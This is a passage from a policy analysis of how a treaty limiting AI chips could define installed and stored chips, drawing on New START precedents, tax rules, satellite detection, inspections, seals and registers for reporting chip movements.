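| Cluster off overnight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Powered server, no cluster network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Hot spare | Yes | Yes | Depends on threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip on a test bench | Depends on bench | Yes | Yes | No | If the bench is there | Probably |

Counting a chip as installed when power is available to it works sensibly in every case except chips on a test bench. The rule would need to be defined much more precisely before it could go into a treaty.

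### Finished servers in crates

Counting a chip as installed once it is in a server has the advantage that its owner could not change its status without taking the server apart. But a chip is often in its server long before it can run. Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* describes the industry's move from modular, relatively cheap servers to integrated rack-scale systems. The maker of a GB300 NVL72 can fit all 72 GPUs into the rack before delivery, so they would all count as installed while the rack was still in its crate.

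Under this rule, all $11 billion worth of racks in Amazon's early deliveries would have counted as installed, including those in warehouses. But as IBTimes UK points out, a rack also needs cooling, networking and integration with the rest of the site before it can run work reliably. Only loose chips and some spare parts would count as stored, so the installed count would be close to the owner's total and a separate limit on it would achieve little.

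The rule is more useful for working out how many chips are in a box. A chip treaty could presume that a sealed NVL72 contains 72 GPUs, much as New START did with missile canisters, and still count all 72 as stored.

### Power the owner can switch off

If a chip counted as installed only when it was drawing enough power, an owner could lower its count by switching chips off. Under a treaty that allowed 100,000 installed chips, an owner with 150,000 in working racks could switch off 50,000 before the count and declare 100,000. It could switch the rest back on the next morning and be 50 per cent over the limit without having moved or built anything. Under New START, a crew at least had to lift a missile out of its silo to lower the deployed count.

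Averaging the power over a longer period would still let the owner use all 150,000 chips on the same training run. The owner could run them all for 20 days and switch them off for ten, which averages 100,000 over the month. A limit on the average would restrict only how much computing the owner did in a month.

The rule would also need a power threshold, since a chip uses less power when idle than when busy. Only a low threshold would include sleeping standby machines like ByteDance's.

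Whether power is available is a better test, but an owner could interfere with that too by unplugging a rack, opening a circuit breaker or leaving out the last length of cable, then claiming that the rack has no supply. The treaty could instead base the test on how long it would take to supply power and whether that would require construction. With a limit of 30 days, for example, a rack that lacked only a cable would count as installed, and a rack waiting for a new substation would count as stored. The same rule should cover cooling, because otherwise an owner could keep liquid-cooled racks out of the installed count by draining their pipes.

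The treaty should count every GPU in a data centre's racks as installed, even if the site lacks the power to run them all at full load. Suppose a hall has 100 GB300 racks, containing 7,200 GPUs, and 10 megawatts for computing. At 142 kilowatts per rack, it could run 70 racks, or 5,040 GPUs, at full load. The owner might want to declare only those 5,040, but the hall could use all 7,200 at once by running them below full power, which usually cuts their speed by a smaller percentage than their electricity use.

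### Networks

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so a network rule would come closest to measuring what worries the treaty's supporters. Scher and colleagues include links in their definition of a "covered chip cluster", which would have to be in a monitored facility. The chips in such a cluster must together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or in memory, and meet at least one of three conditions: being in the same place, having links faster than 25 gigabits a second between separate machines, or being networked to work together.

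The threshold of 25 gigabits a second is meant to be faster than internet connections outside data centres, so that the rule does not apply to ordinary people. Data-centre links are much faster than this. A single GB300 GPU can send 800 gigabits a second to other racks, 32 times the threshold.

This definition can't distinguish installed chips from stored ones. It doesn't mention power, and Scher and colleagues list the GB200 NVL72, an earlier 72-GPU rack, as an example of a covered cluster by itself. A rack still in its crate would apparently qualify, and so would three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building, even if nobody had connected them. That breadth makes sense for deciding which chips to monitor, since an owner can't escape monitoring by unplugging cables.

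A rule that relied only on network connections would be easy to evade, because an owner could disconnect its racks before a count and reconnect them afterwards. It would also leave out servers that do useful work on their own. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, by the figures Scher and colleagues use, which is enough to hold a model of several hundred billion parameters at one byte each. A thousand such servers could run a thousand copies of the model for users or for research without a cluster network.

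If a fast link to other chips were enough to count a chip as installed, an NVL72 still in its crate would qualify, because its 72 GPUs are already wired to one another. A chip should not need a cluster network to count as installed, but an owner should probably have to declare which installed chips share one, since that affects the size of the training run they could support.

### Declared sites

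New START classified bombers by location, and a chip treaty could do the same by counting every chip at a declared data centre as installed. An owner would then have to move chips by truck to change their status, which is harder to hide than switching them on or off.

Location alone is too crude a test. A spare on a shelf in the data centre would count as installed, but a rack in a warehouse across the road would not, even though workers might need only a few days longer to bring the rack into service. The owner of a hall still waiting for electricity would have to count racks as installed when they might not run for a year. The owner could avoid this by keeping those racks in a warehouse, which would lower the installed count without changing how many chips it could run.

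The rule also depends on who decides what counts as a data centre. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes two approaches to classifying facilities. A plant that met the treaty's definition of a production facility counted as one, and the country had to declare it. A repair facility counted as one only if the country declared it as such, partly so that a site with several functions would not need several declarations. Countries could not keep treaty-limited items at any undeclared site, which limited what they could gain from this choice.

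For chips, data centres would need the stricter approach. If owners could decide which of their buildings were data centres, they could wire up a warehouse, run chips there and report them as stored. Any site with enough power and cooling to run AI chips should therefore count as a data centre, whatever its owner calls it. Storage and repair sites could follow the looser approach, with the same ban on keeping chips anywhere undeclared. Many data centres will also contain a repair bench or parts store, so the treaty would need to classify areas within a site rather than whole buildings.

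### What tax records show

Tax authorities have argued for decades about when a machine starts to count. A US business can begin to deduct the cost of equipment once the equipment is "placed in service". The Tax Adviser's *Placed-in-Service Decision Requires Careful Planning* (2007) quotes the test in the tax regulations, which is "a condition or state of readiness and availability for a specifically assigned function". The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, gives an example in *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* (2024). A machine that arrives one year but is not installed and operational until the next enters service in the second year. If it had been ready to use on delivery, it would have entered service in the first year, even if it stood idle.

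That test seems well suited to chips, but officials and courts have applied it inconsistently. The decisions in the table come from the Tax Adviser's survey, except the last, which is an example in an older IRS regulation on investment credits. None of them involved computers, so the comparisons with chips are illustrative.

| Equipment | Situation | In service? | Comparable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
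| Gas-pipeline compressors | In a warehouse until needed | No | Crated rack |
| Nuclear fuel assemblies | Delivered months before use in a reactor | Yes | Crated rack |
| Crane and shredder | Installed, but the utility had not finished the power lines | Yes | Rack awaiting electricity |
| Electricity transmission line | Complete, but its substations were not | No | Rack awaiting electricity |
| Factory production line | Making acceptable products, with testing still to come | Yes | New cluster under test |
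| Replacement parts | Set aside for a particular machine | Yes | Spare pool |

The crane and the transmission line both needed someone else to finish an electrical connection, yet only one counted as in service. In a later case, described by The Tax Adviser, a court required equipment to be ready for "full operation on a regular basis". It ruled that a Challenger jet had not entered service until workers finished the modifications that its owner had said his business needed. By that standard, a server bought for a large training cluster might not be in service until it joined the cluster, even if it could already run a model alone.

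The tax rule also fits spares poorly. In a ruling published by Tax Notes, the IRS held that standby parts bought with a machine begin to depreciate for tax purposes when the machine enters service, even if they are still on the shelf. That makes sense for deciding when a business started to benefit from its purchase, but in a treaty the same rule would count cold spares as installed even though they cannot run.

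The more basic problem is that tax records can miss a chip's move into storage. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), depreciation, the yearly deduction for an asset's cost, starts when the asset enters service and ends when its owner retires it. Moving a chip from a rack to a warehouse would not create a new record unless the owner retired it. Parties to a treaty would need to track that move because the chip could be reinstalled.

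Tax records could still help to check an owner's declarations. An owner near its limit on installed chips would want to say that its new racks were not yet running, but as a taxpayer it would usually want them to enter service as early as possible. CLA's *Data Centers*, a guide by an accounting firm, explains that American businesses can generally deduct the full cost of servers and racking that they acquired and placed in service after 19 January 2025.

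Suppose an American company has 1,000 new racks that cost $4 million each. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting the full $4 billion would save it $840 million. If it told both the tax agency and the treaty inspectors that the racks would not enter service until the following year, it would receive the saving a year late. At 5 per cent interest, the delay would cost about $42 million, or 1 per cent of the racks' price. That might discourage a company from misreporting a few racks for convenience, but it would hardly stop a government that wanted a secret reserve, and a state agency that pays no tax would lose nothing.

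### What company accounts reveal

Investors see much less than the tax agency does. Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* shows that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists "assets not yet in service" separately in its accounts, alongside technical infrastructure and office space. The entry gives only a sum of money, so a reader cannot tell how many chips it covers or how much of the sum is for AI chips.

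The cloud company CoreWeave also treats the start of service as a financial event. In August 2025 its finance chief told analysts that the timing of new data-centre capacity and of GPUs "being placed into service" could make its capital spending vary greatly between quarters, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This suggests that CoreWeave tracks these dates, but his remark did not include the number of GPUs still waiting to enter service.

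A treaty could require owners to show inspectors the underlying records, with a serial number and an in-service date for each rack. These records would still have gaps. A server maker's finished racks have no in-service date, because they are inventory for sale and the IRS does not allow businesses to depreciate inventory. If a data-centre operator leases its chips, the company that owns them will usually hold the record, perhaps in another country with different tax rules.

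### A draft definition

The most robust rule combines a criterion of available power and cooling with a presumption that a chip is installed unless its owner can show that it belongs in another category. The following wording, including its 30-day period and test allowance, is illustrative.

1. An AI chip is installed if it is in a powered slot, whether or not it is switched on, in working order or connected to other chips.
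2. A powered slot is a rack position, at any site, that has enough electricity and cooling to run AI chips, or could have both within 30 days without new construction.
3. A chip is stored, in repair or a cold spare only if it is outside a powered slot and is at a site declared for that purpose, or on its way to one. Any other chip is installed.
4. A rack or server contains the full number of chips for its model unless the owner shows otherwise.
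5. A chip in a declared test slot is in repair. Each owner may have an agreed number of test slots and may use them only for testing.

The presumption in the third clause follows New START, which counted nuclear bombers as deployed by default. An owner that ran chips in an undeclared building could not later describe them as stored. The owner would have broken the declaration rules, and the chips would also count towards its limit on installed chips.

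Hot spares would count as installed under the first clause. Owners might object, but ByteDance's figures suggest that the burden would be small for large jobs. For cold spares, negotiators could borrow from the tax rules on "rotable" parts, also published by Tax Notes. A business can remove a rotable part from a machine, and generally repairs it before refitting it or storing it for later. That describes a repaired GPU well, but the tax category also includes parts in use, which the treaty's category would exclude.

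Test slots are the easiest part of the draft to abuse. A bench that holds one chip is harmless, but a server maker may need to run complete racks under load before shipping them. A hall testing 50 GB300 racks would contain 3,600 GPUs, enough for a substantial training run. Negotiators could count test slots toward the total of powered slots, as New START did with test launchers, but they would still have to find out whether the racks were running tests or real workloads.

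The second clause invites arguments about what counts as new construction. An owner could finish a hall except for one pump and say the supplier needs 60 days to deliver it. The other side might suspect the owner of arranging the delay, and inspectors could not settle the question by looking at the hall. A longer period would catch more of these cases but also include more halls whose delays were genuine.

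A definition also cannot remove the danger from crated racks stored beside empty slots. If workers could connect 20 racks a day, they would bring 1,440 GPUs into service each day and 43,200 in a month, and each GPU would count as stored until it was in place. If negotiators counted a stored chip as installed whenever its owner had an empty slot for it, the chip's status would depend on how many slots the owner had elsewhere, the same oddity that START produced with submarine missiles. Declaring stored chips and empty slots separately would show the danger without that confusion.

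Ordinary data centres create the hardest problem. A typical rack of ordinary servers has roughly enough power for one eight-GPU H100 server, so an owner could replace the ordinary servers with older AI chips. By Bloomberg's figures, about 10 gigawatts of Microsoft's capacity was not centred on AI chips. At 10 kilowatts a rack, that would supply a million racks, enough for eight million H100s. The true number would be much lower, because cooling uses part of the electricity and Microsoft needs its ordinary servers. Still, if every such rack counted as a powered slot, these slots would far outnumber those built for AI.

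Negotiators could count every rack position that held an AI chip, and count empty positions or those filled with ordinary servers only if they could supply at least 40 kilowatts. This would keep the slot count close to the capacity built for modern AI systems. It would also let owners keep a reserve of older, air-cooled chips and enough ordinary racks to run them.

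## How could an outsider check which chips are installed and which are stored?

AI chips that are running use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so an outsider can often find the building they are in. Stored chips use no power and give off no heat, so an outsider would have to check them mainly through purchase records, seals, visits and informants.

### What satellites can see

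Satellite images can show the equipment that cools a building full of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

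Smaller sites look much more ordinary:

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

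Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They note that a single open study shows only that detection is possible at that size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

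The threshold also covers more computing power as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts would run about 70 GB300 racks, which have the computing power of roughly 12,600 H100s.

Finding a data centre does not establish that it holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The cooling equipment gives a rough maximum for the number of chips a building could run at full power, but half of its racks may be empty. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of the building, and the country can refuse overflights.

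### What electricity records add

A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a power company's records, but it could have many causes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and most of them may not contain AI chips. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. An outsider would need the power company's cooperation to see its records, which may not cover electricity that a site generates itself.

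Electricity data are more useful for checking a site that its owner has already declared. If a meter shows that the computers in a hall are using 71 megawatts, and each rack can draw at most 142 kilowatts, then at least 500 racks must be running (71,000 ÷ 142), and a declaration of 400 would be false. The meter can't establish a maximum, because another 300 racks might be switched off and would still count as installed under a definition based on available power.

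### What inspectors can establish inside

Inspectors would have to count the racks on site to find those 300. They could compare the racks with a floor plan, read serial numbers, and check that each rack declared unpowered has no usable electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their data centres and the chips in them, and that inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips.

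A count goes out of date as soon as chips move. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras that watch the chips and gates that both sides monitor, so that nobody could move chips in or out unnoticed. They think data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could use them. The same arrangement would work at a warehouse.

Measurements on the chips themselves could reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes power sensors and network taps (devices that intercept data passing between chips). These are mainly meant to check what work the chips are doing. They would show that a chip was installed and running, but not whether a chip giving no signal was broken, switched off or missing. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around such devices until researchers have developed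 them much further. For counting installed chips, it might be more useful to have an electrician check the racks against a list.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away and that the position would be imprecise. A chip needs power and an internet connection to reply, so one in a crate would not respond.

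### Chips with a known owner but no known address

Public data show who owns most AI chips, but show the locations of far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78 per cent) to the companies that owned them. It had identified the facilities that housed about 3 million (15 per cent), using permits, company documents and satellite images.

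The 15 per cent understates what a thorough search could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

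The limit is less effective against a hidden stockpile. A company's purchase of 500,000 chips may be public knowledge, but the sales record doesn't show whether the chips are in a data hall, a declared warehouse or a secret location.

### A thousand racks in a warehouse

An ordinary warehouse could hold 1,000 crated GB300 racks. The racks would contain 72,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 180,000 H100s, and would cost $4 billion at an assumed $4 million per rack. If each crate takes up two square metres and the aisles double the space needed, storing them would take 4,000 square metres of floor, a little over half a football pitch.

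| | In crates | Running at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by the racks | None | Up to 142 megawatts |
| Cooling needed | None | Enough for 142 megawatts of heat |
| Visible from a satellite | An ordinary warehouse | A large data centre |

Once running, the racks would use 14 times as much power as the satellite threshold. While they are in the warehouse, an outside observer has nothing to measure, and the building's lights and heating would look the same whatever was stored there.

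Satellite images may still give some warning before the racks start running. An owner without 142 megawatts of spare capacity would have to build it, which takes months and is hard to miss. If the owner already had 1,000 empty powered slots, the images might show little except trucks. Outsiders can therefore watch slots more easily than stored chips, which is a practical reason to count slots.

### Following the paper

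An outsider could estimate the chips in storage by subtraction:

chips not installed = chips acquired − chips installed − chips sold or destroyed

Subtracting the installed chips from all the chips an owner has gives a number that includes spares and chips in repair. That number is also much less accurate than the figures used to calculate it. Suppose an owner has acquired a million chips, give or take 3 per cent, has installed 800,000, give or take 2 per cent, and has not sold or destroyed any. The number not installed is then 200,000, give or take 23 per cent, so it could be anywhere from 154,000 to 246,000.

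Serial numbers would reduce the error, because inspectors could follow individual chips instead of comparing totals. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. From a distance, a lost AI chip is hard to tell from any other computer part. Tracking works best for new chips. Millions of older chips were already in use before anyone kept a central list, so the first declaration under a treaty would be the hardest to check. Chips hidden then would lose some of their value each year as better ones appeared.

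Seals suit stored chips well because nobody needs to open a crate until the chips leave storage. An inspector could put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each crate and on later visits check only that it was intact. Seals would be a nuisance in a data hall, where an owner of 100,000 chips that replaced 16 a day would have to break them constantly.

New START used seals in a similar way. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes retired bombers at the Davis-Monthan base in Arizona that workers had wrapped against the weather. Russian inspectors could seal the weapons bays and check the seals on each visit. If a seal was damaged, they could look inside the bay and reseal it.

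Before sealing the crates, inspectors would have to check that the chips were inside. An owner might declare 1,000 full crates while running some of the racks elsewhere. The table gives the number of randomly chosen crates that inspectors would have to open to find at least one empty crate.

| Empty crates among 1,000 | Opened for a 90% chance | Opened for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 43 |
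| 50 | 44 | 86 |
| 10 | 205 | 368 |

Ten empty crates would mean 720 missing GPUs, equivalent to about 1,800 H100s. Sampling works well for catching large violations, but catching small ones requires checking many more crates. It also can't reveal a warehouse the owner never declared.

An outsider would probably need an informant to find a secret warehouse of chips. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six ways of checking compliance. They consider whistleblowing and interviews fairly simple, with good precedents, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, while a secret warehouse might need a dozen people. More people would know about the purchase, though, because buying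 $4 billion worth of racks involves accountants, insurers, customs officers and the manufacturer's sales staff.

### New START's two kinds of inspection

New START had one kind of inspection for bases and another mainly for places where countries kept non-deployed arms. In Type One inspections, up to ten times a year, inspectors visited missile, submarine and bomber bases to check the declared numbers of deployed and non-deployed items. At a missile base, they counted the warheads on one missile and could also choose one launcher that was supposed to be empty and confirm that it was.

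Each country could carry out up to eight Type Two inspections a year, with no more than two at the same facility. These inspections covered storage and repair sites, loading facilities, test ranges and training sites. Inspectors could also use them to confirm that the other country had destroyed or converted an item, or that a site it had removed from the list was no longer in use for treaty purposes.

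The procedure left little time to rearrange a site. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but normally named the site only after the team had landed. Within an hour of the deadline for naming it, the host had to stop removing missiles, and anything big enough to hide one, from the site. The host then had to get the inspectors there within 24 hours of their naming it.

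At a storage site, up to ten inspectors received a written list of the missiles and a diagram of where each one was. They had 24 hours to read the serial numbers, measure the missiles and look for any that were not on the list. If a container was large enough to hold a missile, they could have it partly uncovered and, if they still had doubts, have the object inside taken out. American Trident missiles sat in large loading tubes and took a lot of work to unpack, so the two sides agreed that Russian inspectors could ask for only one to be removed from its tube each year and had to look at the rest through hatches.

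### What inspectors would do at a warehouse or repair depot

In a Type One inspection for chips, inspectors would visit a data centre to count the installed chips, check some of the slots declared empty, and look at any parts store or repair bench on the site. A Type Two inspection would cover warehouses, server makers' stocks, repair depots, former data centres and the places where owners destroy chips. No published proposal appears to set out this division, so these details are illustrative.

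At a warehouse, inspectors would count the crates, check the seals, open a sample of crates and look for any that are not on the list. They would also check that the building did not have enough power and cooling to run the racks, since a building with enough of both would be a data centre.

New START's rule about container size would work for complete racks but not for loose chips, because almost any box could hold one. A chip agreement could instead require owners to keep stored chips in standard sealed containers, and treat any loose AI chip found outside them as a violation unless it was in a declared repair area or parts store.

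A repair depot is harder to inspect because its contents keep changing. If repairs take 60 days, an inspector who returns after six months should not see any of the same chips. Any chip still there would need an explanation, such as a shortage of parts. Inspectors could pick some serial numbers and ask for the date each chip left its rack, its fault, and the serial number of its replacement. They would also need to count the working spares during the same visit.

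Eight visits a year would probably be too few. If a country had 200 warehouses and depots and inspectors chose eight at random, each site would have a 4 per cent chance of a visit that year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, is a closer model. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. At the same rate, 200 chip sites would need about 460 verification activities a year.

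Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In agreements between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often, and those organisations relied far more on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main method, with site visits to investigate anything unusual.

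That order makes sense for running chips but less for stored ones. The proposed monitoring network would use electricity data, semiconductor export data, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that owners volunteer. Export data are the most likely of these to reveal anything about a stored chip. A warehouse would need routine visits, or at least cameras and seals that inspectors had installed on an earlier visit.

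Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry about staffing. Inspectors at existing agencies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for counting chips than for investigating what they are computing, because an inspector can check a seal without understanding machine learning.

### Keeping secrets during inspections

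The strongest objection to inspections is that they would help rivals and spies. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who studied a country's chip inventories, networks and workloads could learn how fast the country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even records of which chips are out of service could reveal how reliable its computers are. A rival company could use a warehouse list to work out how many racks a company had bought and how far behind schedule its construction was.

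New START's negotiators faced the same problem with objects at least as secret. Inspectors could speak to staff only through escorts, and only the host could take photographs. Inspectors could not publish what they learned unless both governments agreed, even after they left the role. When they counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover each one so that they could see how many there were without seeing the design.

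A count of chips could use similar methods. The host could cover network cables and screens while inspectors counted trays, and a sealed crate would reveal even less. Inspectors would not need access to any software, model or data. Daley's concerns are more serious for the agreement he has in mind. It would require countries to declare large training runs, and checking those declarations means examining how the chips are used.

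Serial numbers are more sensitive, since a full list with dates would reveal purchases, failures and movements. As a compromise, the owner could deposit a locked list before each inspection and unlock only the entries that inspectors chose. The owner could not rewrite the list after learning the inspectors' choices, and the inspectors would never see most of it. They would still learn the totals, which the treaty would require the owner to declare anyway.

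Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. He says researchers have reduced unwanted disclosures in six narrow tasks, but that nobody has shown filterability can work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also warns that better AI could extract more from old inspection records, so a country has to consider what a rival might infer from them years later.

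Some sites may remain closed to inspectors. New START allowed a country to exempt a base temporarily in exceptional circumstances, such as when it was supporting a military operation elsewhere. A chip treaty could have a similar exception, but permanently secret sites would need a small fixed sub-limit, like the one New START set for test bombers.

Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and technical experts can't make that decision for them. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Negotiators who couldn't agree on warehouse inspections might likewise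 limit only installed chips.

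## How would movements between categories be reported?

The United States and Russia kept their New START counts current by sharing a database and notifying each other when an item moved or changed status. Together they sent about 2,100 notices a year. Repairs alone could cause more than 100,000 moves or status changes a year for an owner of one million AI chips, so negotiators would have to decide which changes owners must report promptly and which they could report later in a periodic total.

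### New START's database and notices

Each country first sent a complete set of data, accurate as of the day the treaty took effect. It then updated the whole database every six months and reported most changes in between as they happened. The table lists the main deadlines from Part Four of the treaty's Protocol.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | Full data within 45 days |
| Six-month period ends | Full update within 30 days |
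| An item changes status, or a non-deployed item moves to another site | Notice within five days |
| A solid-fuelled missile leaves its factory | Notice at least 48 hours before |
| A country converts or eliminates an item | Notice at least 30 days before work starts, then within five days of the start and of the finish |

A notice of a change gave the number and type of the items, the place and its coordinates, the date and any unique identifier. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a move required two entries, one for the item's departure and one for its arrival. Removing a missile from its silo also changed two records, the missile's and the silo's.

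The 48-hour warning gave the other country time to watch the factory by satellite as the missile came out. Without the 30-day limit on moving a missile between sites, a country could have kept missiles permanently "in transit", away from the sites inspectors could visit.

The messages went through each government's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center on standard forms. The sender numbered the forms in order through the year, so a gap would have revealed a missing message. Other forms let a country query a notice or correct its own mistakes.

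Changes in the number of warheads on deployed missiles were exempt from the five-day rule and appeared only in the six-monthly update. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) points out that when a missile went from its launcher into storage, its warheads left the deployed count too. American analysts could therefore use notices of these moves to adjust their estimate of Russia's total between updates.

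Under New START, each country could publish data about its own forces, but it needed the other's agreement to release any data it had received from the other, except the three capped totals.

### The volume of notices, and their end

*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, cites a State Department count of 25,449 notices exchanged between the two countries by 1 February 2023. That is an average of about 2,120 a year, or nearly six a day, over the almost 12 years the treaty had been in force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a total of 1,800 for the first year. These figures include notices about inspections and missile launches as well as changes of status.

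Russia stopped sending notices on 28 February 2023, and the United States began withholding its own on 1 June. Russia still promised to observe New START's limits. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far above them in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without the notices, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one. It might not be able to rule out even a large violation involving stored chips, which satellites cannot detect.

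The notices may also have contributed to the treaty's collapse. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes the duty to report bombers' locations as the "final straw" in Russia's decision to suspend participation. Ukraine was then attacking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. This is a Russian account, and the United States considered the suspension legally invalid. But the same worry applies to chips, because an up-to-date list of warehouses would help a saboteur, though large data centres are easy to find without one.

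### Two registers for chips

Scher and Thiergart propose a register of chips and a register of data centres. For the chip register, owners or data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are. After a sale, the register would show the new owner and location. Amazon's early purchases of racks would therefore produce an entry when Amazon took ownership, even if the racks stayed in a supplier's warehouse.

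The second register would cover data centres that have no AI chips but could hold them later. One possible threshold is electricity use above 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. A threshold based on the power a site can supply would be better for counting empty slots, because a finished hall with a 50-megawatt supply and no chips uses very little electricity but could hold many powered slots.

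The chip register and the data-centre register would serve roughly the same purpose as New START's missile and launcher records. When workers installed a stored rack, the chip register would show 72 GPUs moving from stored to installed, and the data-centre register would show one fewer empty slot. Scher and Thiergart's chip register lists only each chip's owner and location, so a treaty with separate counts would also have to record whether each chip is installed or stored.

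They think governments could set up both registers within a year if political will were comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

All parties would need to use the same date for the first declaration, as they did under New START. Suppose one company sells 10,000 chips to another on 3 March. If the buyer's list is accurate as of 1 March and the seller's as of 5 March, the chips appear on neither list.

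Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand deliberate cheating. An owner could, for example, engrave a registered chip's number on an unregistered one. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it, or by a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. Many chips already have some version of this, but it may not be secure enough. A chip must be powered on to be checked this way, so the method would not suit chips in sealed crates. It would suit repair benches, where technicians could check each chip on arrival and again before it left.

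New START's launchers belonged to the two governments, but most AI chips belong to companies. A company would therefore have to report movements to its own government, which would pass the report to the other side or to an international regulator. If the whole process were limited to five days, the company might have three days and the government two.

Companies would want the detailed entries kept secret. Governments could publish national totals, but in a country with only two large owners, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn the other's holdings.

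### The traffic from a million chips

For an owner of one million installed chips, at the assumed removal rate of 6 per cent:

1,000,000 × 0.06 = 60,000 removals a year

If a spare replaces each failed chip, the owner has another 60,000 changes to report, from spare to installed. That brings the total to 120,000 a year, or about 330 a day, which is 57 times the average daily number of New START notices from both countries combined. If every failed chip returns from repair to the spare pool, that adds 60,000 more changes.

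Growth would add far more changes to report. If the fleet doubled in a year, the owner would install another million chips and take delivery of at least as many. The owner would report more than two million changes if it listed each chip, or about 28,000 if it listed complete 72-GPU racks.

Each chip would generate fewer reports than a missile launcher did. The two countries had 1,559 launchers and bombers between them in September 2022, so New START produced about 1.4 notices a year for each one. Repairs would produce 0.12 notices a year for each installed chip, but the total number of notices would be high because there are so many chips.

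Computers could easily send and store 180,000 short records a year, but resolving mistakes would be much harder. If 1 per cent of the records had a wrong serial number, date or place, the two sides would have to investigate 1,800 discrepancies a year, almost as many as the notices sent in an average year under New START. Many would look like missing chips until someone explained them.

### Fewer reports, and what they could hide

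The simplest way to reduce the number of reports is to report a removal and its replacement together, which would halve the total from 120,000 a year to 60,000 without withholding any information. An owner could cut it further, to 365, by sending one file a day that lists every change, much as New START let a country report the conversion or elimination of several items in one message. The files would still contain every serial number, so the other side would lose only the order of events within each day.

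Reporting by tray reduces the number of entries when technicians replace a whole tray because of one bad GPU. With four GPUs to a tray, 60,000 faults would take 240,000 GPUs out of racks and put 240,000 others in. Listing trays instead of individual GPUs would cut the entries from 480,000 to 120,000. But inspectors could not tell from a tray's number whether all four of its GPUs were still there, so they would have to open some trays.

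Reporting by rack would eliminate repair notices, because a rack stays installed while technicians replace its parts. But the register would soon be out of date. At the assumed removal rate, a rack of 72 GPUs has about four faults a year, so after a year about four of its 18 trays would have been replaced. An inspector who found unfamiliar serial numbers could not tell an ordinary repair from a secret exchange.

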